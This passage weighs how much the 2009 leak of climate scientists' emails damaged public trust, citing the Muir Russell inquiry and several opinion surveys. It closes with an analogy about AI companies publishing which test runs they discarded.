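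This case supports John less well than it first appears to. Scientists do often call a neat technique a trick, but an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, found in July 2010 that the graph was misleading. Scientists may combine two kinds of data, but Jones should have said plainly that he had. The inquiry did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, though it criticised them for consistently failing to be properly open. Jones had also asked colleagues to delete emails about an international climate report after someone had requested such material under freedom of information law. Even a reader with an accurate picture of science had reason to trust the unit somewhat less on openness, though not on whether the planet was warming.

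Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities studied how the leaked emails affected American opinion. The share of adults who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 per cent in November 2008 to 57 per cent in January 2010. The leak can't explain most of this. Pew found that the share who said there was solid evidence of warming also fell from 71 to 57 per cent between April 2008 and early October 2009, weeks before the leak. A weak economy and less news coverage of climate change may have contributed.

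Leiserowitz and colleagues also asked about the emails directly. Just under a third of adults had heard of the story, and about half of those, or roughly one adult in seven, said it had lowered their trust in scientists. Most of the loss was among people with conservative or strongly individualist views. People's values influenced how they interpreted the evidence, much as in Dan Kahan's experiment with the imaginary climate experts. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming.

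Jon Krosnick of Stanford University found an even smaller effect when he surveyed 1,000 Americans in June 2010. Only 9 per cent both knew about the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, while 71 per cent still trusted environmental scientists at least moderately. His question set a higher bar, since people can trust scientists less without thinking they should not be trusted. Trust has also proved durable, as people surveyed by Walter and colleagues fourteen years after the leak rated climate scientists about as trustworthy as scientists in general.

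The leak therefore gives John only limited support. Some people lost trust over an innocent word, but far fewer than his argument might suggest, and many of them already had political reasons to doubt climate science. The leak also tested how people react to exposure, not to openness. If Jones had explained under his graph how he joined the two kinds of data, his critics could still have disputed the join, but they could hardly have accused him of hiding it. An AI company could similarly protect itself by routinely publishing which test results it had discarded and why. If an employee's message about "throwing out the bad run" then leaked, people could look up which run she meant.
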